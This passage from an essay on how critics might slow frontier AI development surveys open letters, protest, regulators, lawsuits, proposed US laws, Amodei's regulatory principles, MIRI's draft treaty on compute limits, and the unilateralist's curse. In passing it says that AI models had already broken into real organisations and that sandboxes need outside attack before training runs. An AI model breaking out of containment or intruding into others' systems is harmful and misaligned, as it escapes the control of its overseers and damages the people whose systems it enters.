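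The employee letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had far fewer signatures but probably more influence per signature. Its signers worked for the companies they wanted to slow down, and they asked only for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. The AI Futures Project published detailed proposals about a week later, and Amodei used the letter's phrase in the title of his September essay. Mainly, the letter turned a general worry into a policy that people could draft. It didn't persuade President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

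Lawful protest needs little expertise and can show politicians that ordinary people care, but its direct effect on developers has been small. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that it stop, and the company carried on. The campaign group PauseAI made a narrower complaint that summer. It objected that Google had released a model before publishing the safety information it had promised, and about 60 British politicians signed the group's letter. A broken promise is a good subject for a protest because people can object to it without accepting an estimate of the risk of extinction.

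### The pause on gain-of-function research

Critics of dangerous virus experiments got a government pause on a whole line of research, which critics of AI have not. The U.S. Government (2014) defined this gain-of-function research as research that improves a pathogen's ability to cause disease. In two 2011 studies, researchers gave a form of bird flu the ability to spread through the air between ferrets. Some scientists thought the knowledge that might be gained wasn't worth the risk of an accident or an attack.

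Laboratory accidents strengthened the critics' case. In 2014, the public learned that government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and other dangerous pathogens. On 17 October that year, the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more easily transmitted in mammals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, gave the laboratory incidents as background in its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). The pause cut off 21 studies, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*, though NIH later exempted ten of them.

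The government had said the pause would last until a broad review produced a new policy. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for deciding which experiments to fund. NIH says every step of the review was open to the public, but Burki found scientists still split over the benefits and risks. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* says the framework left important questions unanswered, such as how journals should report the results. In 2019, it emerged that the government had approved two bird flu projects under the new system without publishing its reasons, which annoyed critics who had expected more openness.

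The critics won a delay and a new review process, but nobody knows whether the pause prevented an accident. It applied only to work the American government paid for, so a private or foreign laboratory could continue. That limit is the main reason the pause would be hard to repeat with AI. The break-ins of 2026 were at least as alarming as the anthrax incidents, and many of the critics are experts, but the leading AI developers pay for their own training, so a government can't stop them by withholding a grant.

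### Who can block a model today

Critics can complain to a regulator, and occasionally this gets quick results. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. OpenAI restored access with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages. The authority was enforcing privacy law, so its order didn't address dangerous abilities or affect training.

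The European Union now has a law aimed more directly at the danger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model in Europe. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. However, the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market.

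American states have weaker powers. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as transparency legislation. Developers have to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but the states can't block the release of a dangerous model. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* explains that a federal order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily show models to the government before release.

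| Authority | Power over release | Power over training |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | No clear power |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Can seek fines for breaking the transparency rules | None |
| US federal government | A voluntary scheme for early access | No general licensing power |
| Courts | Can order a halt if a plaintiff proves a case | The same |

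A regulator may have no power to stop a planned training run, even if critics are right that it is too dangerous. A complaint therefore has the best chance if it identifies a specific breach, such as a missing incident report.

### Lawsuits against the collider

A court can order a developer to stop, and a small group of critics can ask for that order without persuading a parliament first. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who feared it would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, tried this in Switzerland, Germany and Hawaii, and at the European Court of Human Rights (Johnson, *The Black Hole Case*, 2009).

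Every suit failed before a court had examined the physics. CERN has immunity in Switzerland under a treaty. The German plaintiff tried to make her government use its membership of CERN to prevent full-power operation, and lost. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a request for urgent measures in a short e-mail without giving reasons. In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho argued that the American government should have prepared an environmental report because it had helped pay for the collider. Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate concerned more than just physicists, but she ruled that the American contribution was too small for the environmental law to apply. Winning would only have gotten the plaintiffs a delay while officials wrote the report.

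American judges are reluctant to forbid something merely because it is unsafe. Until a careless driver injures someone, for example, a court usually has no victim to protect. But judges have made exceptions. In a 1946 case, a coal company in Kentucky wanted to remove the pillars that held up its mine, and a railway feared this would cause landslides. The trial judge refused to stop the company because he thought a landslide was too unlikely to hit a passing train. The appeal court reversed his decision, writing that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

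Johnson thinks this reasoning fits the collider well. But taken literally, "at whatever odds" would forbid railways as well as mines, which is also the problem with the strong precautionary principle, so a judge still needs some idea of how likely the disaster is.

### How a court could judge a risk it can't calculate

In the collider case, a judge would have struggled to find a neutral expert. CERN said that half the world's particle physicists came there for their research, and all five members of its safety group worked in its theory division. Some of the safety arguments also depended on physics that the collider was supposed to investigate, such as whether space has extra dimensions.

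Johnson proposes that the judge examine the people and the argument instead of recalculating the risk. The judge would ask whether the underlying theory might be defective, whether the scientists might have made mistakes, whether they had been too ready to believe good news, and whether they had an interest in the answer. A long argument deserves more suspicion than a short one because bias can affect more of its steps. The judge would also compare what the experts say in defence of the experiment with what they say about the same science elsewhere.

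Some questions from outside critics would have been awkward for CERN to answer. Its chief science officer said that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. In 2007, one of the collider's magnet units failed in a test because of a design mistake that four engineering reviews had missed. Both facts are reasons to give CERN's assurances somewhat less weight, though neither is evidence that black holes are dangerous.

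The method's weakness is that it measures how far to trust an assurance, and an untrustworthy assurance can still be true. The collider has run for years without causing a catastrophe, so a judge who had stopped it because CERN's scientists were biased would have acted on a false alarm. Johnson's questions are therefore more useful for deciding whether to order an independent review than for deciding whether to close a project.

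### Lawsuits against AI developers

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they want an immediate ban on each company developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems.

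Johnson's comparison between what experts say in court and what they say elsewhere works in an unusual way here, because CERN's physicists publicly said there was no danger, while AI executives have spent years saying that their technology might end civilisation. The plaintiffs quote these executives at length and cite a filing in which Anthropic told American financial regulators that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

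The nonprofits have other advantages over the collider's opponents. The companies have no treaty immunity, and their models have already broken into real organisations, so the judge doesn't have to rely entirely on predictions. But the nonprofits are asking for a lot. A judge would have to define "more capable", supervise five of the world's most valuable companies and consider what their foreign competitors would do in the meantime. A narrower order would be easier to justify, such as one barring any company from starting a large RL run until an independent team has attacked its sandbox.

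In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending when the nonprofits sued, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They also want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Nobody knows how to demonstrate that, so such an order could amount to a ban.

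Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* describes a proposed class action in 2023 that asked a court for a freeze, alongside complaints about personal data, but no freeze followed. So far, the lawsuits have done more to publicise the companies' own statements than to stop their work.

### What new laws would add

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest American bill in September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill but that it had little chance of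 passing in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол*, but Trump could veto the bill.

The bill defines superintelligence partly as AI capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, so the ban would be as hard to enforce early as a rule against building AGI. The temporary pause is more useful to anyone who wants to stop a project before it becomes dangerous.

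Amodei's proposals are milder but also deal with the early stage. In June, he wanted the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. His five principles of 30 November go further, because officials could also block training and internal use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers would have to assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, use it internally or release it, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
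- A government agency or licensed testers would examine models, and officials could block those with unacceptable risks.
- Companies would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A model that greatly advanced the frontier could not help improve its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could block training or deployment if a model reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

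He wants these to be minimum standards, so states could add stricter ones and companies would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. If a developer trained a new frontier model every three months, the waiting period would take up between two thirds and nearly all of the time between models. Casar replied that AI too powerful to control needs a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

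The AI Futures Project would start with stronger and simpler rules. Its easiest option is a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-term alternative would reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish. Inspectors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really safety work, because a company that used the 25% to improve its models would have to give its competitors the results. Another option would let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research, three times Amodei's upper figure.

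### Captured regulators and foreign rivals

Regulators can make a project safer only if they are competent and independent. Freedom Bunker quotes the AI entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who complains that Amodei thinks hard about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the largest companies to write rules that keep others out.

Anthropic's June framework partly addresses the second complaint because it would exempt small developers. It would cover only companies that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But a new company with no revenue and a $900 million research budget could train a very capable model without being covered. A critic worried about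 a particular newcomer should check whether a proposed law would apply to it.

Even a law that covers the right companies may be easy to satisfy on paper. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy. He expects that a less willing company could produce a risk report that looks fine but reveals little.

The AI Futures Project worries about both weak and malicious regulators. Companies will press assessors to call their models safe, and a hostile government could use a subjective risk assessment to punish a company it disliked. A fixed limit on computing power applies to everyone equally, so it is harder to abuse, but it also stops some harmless work. In his June essay, Amodei proposes limiting the blocking power to four kinds of risk and adding safeguards against political favouritism. That is sensible, and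 publishing the reasons for each decision would also help.

The objection that rivals will catch up is stronger against a purely American law. Freedom Bunker says a Chinese model released in November scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which learn from American models' answers and may steal American algorithms. That would reduce the advantage China gains from such a law but not remove it, because Chinese developers also do their own research. As with any pause by one country, a 90-day wait is easier to defend than an indefinite ban.

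### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once Goertzel's sharpest critic, have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

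Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban's threshold is a hundredth of the one in the American state laws, and it would cover new models the size of DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese developer released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models.

Inspectors would find and track AI chips, and nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, so the two limits are fairly well matched. However, someone who secretly linked 20 such groups could reach the training limit in three months, so inspectors would also have to look for connections between small sites.

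The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms. It needs to, because at the rate of improvement that Epoch AI estimated, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 10²⁶ today after about four and a half years. These restrictions are probably the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher with a new idea may need only a laptop, whereas a data centre needs a great deal of electricity.

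Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up useful AI, end America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

Earlier weapons treaties show how much inspection matters. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The later Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. It didn't prevent every violation, but it suggests that rivals can dismantle dangerous weapons together if they can check on one another.

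### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that ten critics independently examine a harmless project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it must be stopped. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

If ten critics independently assess a harmless project, each with a 95% chance of being right, and any one of them can stop it alone, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. With 50 critics, the chance is 92%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. The critic who acts is usually the one with the most extreme estimate, and that critic is more likely than the others to have made an error.

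The curse also applies to developers. If ten companies each have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous training run is safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 40%. This is a reason for both sides to share decisions, and the developers' version is worse because a catastrophe can't be undone.

Critics can reduce the problem by agreeing not to act until several of them have independently reached the same conclusion. The table shows how often a group of ten would act under different rules.

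| Critics who must agree | Harmless project | Dangerous project, if each critic has a 60% chance of seeing the danger | Dangerous project, if each has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Nearly 100% | 97% |
| 2 | 9% | Nearly 100% | 85% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 62% |

Waiting for three critics works very well if the danger is fairly easy to see. If it is hard to see, the same rule misses more than a third of dangerous projects, so waiting for two may be better.

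A critic can also learn from other critics' decisions. Suppose one critic is alarmed, and nine others have looked at the same evidence and are not. If each critic would notice a dangerous project 60% of the time, that pattern is about 200 times as likely for a harmless project as for a dangerous one. But some critics may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs or are waiting for somebody else to speak, like the students in the smoke-filled room experiment. The alarmed critic should ask the others privately what they think before drawing conclusions from their silence.

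Consultation matters most when one person could act alone, the action is hard to reverse and several others have had the same opportunity. Publishing a company's confidential documents is an example, since they can't be withdrawn afterwards. A lawsuit needs some consultation because a weak case might set a bad precedent, though the judge provides a check. Signing an open letter needs less, because one signature achieves little by itself, and asking a developer a question doesn't require any.

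Violence and sabotage are wrong, and they are especially bad responses to an uncertain risk. They can injure or kill people because of one person's estimate, and that harm can't be undone if the estimate proves wrong. They also wouldn't work, because developers keep copies of their models and rivals would continue. An attack would discredit peaceful critics and give companies a good reason to become more secretive. Johnson cites a 2008 news report about threats to researchers at the Large Hadron Collider, made by people who were frightened of the machine, which turned out to be harmless.

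### Matching the action to one's confidence

An attempt to stop a project can do good if the project is dangerous and harm if it isn't. Let p be the probability that the project is dangerous, b the benefit of succeeding if it is, and h the harm of succeeding if it isn't. If s is the chance that the attempt succeeds and c is what it costs the critic to try, the attempt is worthwhile when

s × (pb − (1 − p)h) > c.

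Suppose a critic thinks there is a 10% chance that a project is dangerous. A successful lawsuit to close it would do 100 units of good if the project is dangerous and 5 units of harm if it is harmless. The lawsuit has only a 2% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.11 units before costs. A successful request for an outside test of the sandbox would do 10 units of good if the project is dangerous and 0.1 units of harm through delay if it is harmless. The request has a 20% chance of success, so its expected value is 0.18 units before costs, and it costs far less than a lawsuit. The critic should therefore start with the request.

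If p were 4%, the lawsuit would have a negative value, because the likely harm from winning would outweigh the likely benefit. The request would still be worthwhile if it cost little. Critics don't know these numbers precisely, but they can usually say which of these descriptions fits them best:

| What the critic can honestly say | Suitable action | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "I can describe a route to disaster, but not how likely it is" | Private questions, then published criticism | An answer, or a specific piece of evidence |
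| "The risk probably justifies a delay, though informed people disagree" | Refusing work or investment, an open letter, lawful protest | A short pause with a stated test for resuming |
| "I have evidence that the developer is breaking a rule or hiding a serious danger" | A protected disclosure or a complaint to a regulator | An investigation, and a halt to the step in question |
| "Several independent assessors think the risk is far too high" | A lawsuit or an emergency law | An order against the dangerous step |
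| "Any developer using these methods would be too dangerous" | General legislation and a treaty | A limit on everyone |

If a developer ignores a reasonable request, the critic may want to take stronger action. That is easier to justify if the developer has refused to let outsiders run a private test than if it has only declined to publish its security details.
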